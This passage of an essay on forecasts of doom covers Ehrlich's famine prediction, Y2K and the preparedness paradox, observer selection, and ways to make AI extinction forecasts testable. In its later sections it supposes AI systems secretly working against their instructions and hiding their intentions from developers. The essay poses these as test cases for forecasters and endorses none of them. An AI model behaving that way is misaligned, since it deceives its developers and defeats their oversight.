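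Ehrlich's warning did not cause the increase in food production that a defender could credit with preventing the disaster. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because of new high-yield varieties. Fear of famine had motivated the plant breeders and the foundations that paid them, but their work began in the 1940s, and Indian farmers were already planting the new wheat when Ehrlich's book came out.

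The wording of the prediction rules out this defence anyway. Ehrlich had said that a crash programme could not prevent the famines, so the success of such a programme counts against his prediction. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a P(doom) of 95% because they think a halt would hardly help could not fairly credit the halt if governments imposed one and everyone survived.

In 2009 Paul and Anne Ehrlich wrote that the most serious flaw of *The Population Bomb* may have been that it was too optimistic about the future. They may yet be right, but if forecasters postpone a predicted disaster each time it fails to happen, its absence can never count against the theory that predicts it.

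### False alarms and false credit

Successful precautions can look like a waste of money because the disaster they were meant to prevent never happens. This is often called the preparedness paradox. A reader of Quiggin's article on Y2K complains that journalists will write a negative story whatever people do. If nothing happens, the reader says, journalists will write that people who prepared wasted money and that people who didn't were "lucky but stupid".

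Voters make a similar mistake. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A government that halted AI development would have the same problem. People would see the cost every year, and the halt would look less necessary the longer they went without a catastrophe.

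People can also make the opposite mistake and credit a warning that prevented nothing. In December 1954 a small group near Chicago, led by Dorothy Martin, expected a great flood. When it did not come, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. The same excuse would work for any predicted flood that did not come, so the lack of a flood could not count against the group's beliefs.

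Quiggin describes a more ordinary version of this in large organisations before 2000. Managers who recommended checking everything took little risk, because if nothing failed at New Year they could credit the repairs. Those who preferred to fix faults as they appeared would save some money if they were right, but would be blamed if anything important broke.

Harel's check on a theory's earlier predictions is a partial safeguard. If the theory was wrong before anyone reacted to it, the reaction is a poor excuse for its later failures. Someone who says a disaster was averted should also have evidence besides the fact that it did not happen, such as tests of old software or measurements of the atmosphere.

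### A record that contains only failures

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so every extinction forecast that people can look back on has not come true. This weakens a common argument against high estimates of the risk, which is that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong.

The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example suggests that survival can be evidence about the risk of extinction, though some people conclude that it cannot. They argue that survivors could not have observed anything else and should therefore treat their own survival as given, which makes the likelihood ratio 1 whatever the risk was. In Leslie's example, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose, because survival is much more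 likely if they did.

Twenty past prophecies cannot all have been right to give extinction a 95% chance, since the chance of surviving twenty independent risks of that size is practically zero. Most of them must have been unfounded. This is a good reason to distrust the methods behind them, but weak evidence about a forecast that uses a different method. The failure of a prophecy based on a comet or on scripture, for example, shows little about how hard it is to control AI.

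The one-sided record also makes it hard to judge who deserves trust. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in each decade, and a sceptic keeps saying that it is close to zero. The sceptic has a 73% chance of looking right for three decades in a row. If extinction then happens, nobody will be left to correct the record. Forecasts of wars, pandemics and financial crises are a fairer way to compare sceptics with people who warn of disaster, because people survive these events and can check who was right.

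### Keeping a forecast of doom testable

Warners can make their views easier to test by predicting events that would happen well before any catastrophe. Suppose they give a 70% chance that within three years a developer will discover that one of its AI systems has been secretly working against its instructions for months, and sceptics give this a 20% chance. If it happens, an observer who began with 50% credence in the warners' view should raise it to 78%, because the warners thought the discovery 3.5 times as likely as the sceptics did. If it doesn't happen, the observer's credence should fall to 27%. Predictions are most useful when the two sides disagree strongly about them and they come due before people have had much time to react.

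The event must also be closely connected to the danger. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. They fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576. Metal prices are a poor guide to whether people will starve, but many people treated the result as settling the whole dispute about population. Later research also found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in more than half of the ten-year periods since 1900.

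Warners can strengthen that connection by naming the mechanism they fear. No one can safely test the claim that AI will kill everyone. But researchers can at least partly test the claim that training AI systems to pursue long-term goals will make them hide their intentions from their developers, because they can look for this behaviour in systems too weak to do much harm. They could continue such tests even during a halt. However, either warners or sceptics can dismiss an unwelcome result by saying that stronger systems will behave differently, so both sides should state in advance which systems would count as a fair test.

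Forecasters should write down the conditions on their estimates before anyone knows the outcome, and say what they would conclude if everyone survived. For example, someone who warned of disaster and wrote that companies' voluntary promises would not count as a response could not later claim that those promises had prevented it. Sceptics should also say in advance which accidents or near misses would change their minds. Otherwise, they could dismiss each one as proof that existing precautions work.

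Written conditions would be most useful after a partial response, such as a treaty that covers only some countries, because each side could otherwise describe the response afterwards to suit its own view. Suppose the warners had said beforehand that such a treaty would leave a 40% risk of disaster, and the sceptics had said 3%. If no disaster followed, a 50% credence in the warners' view would fall to 38%, and neither side could change that result by deciding later that the treaty had been stronger or weaker than expected.
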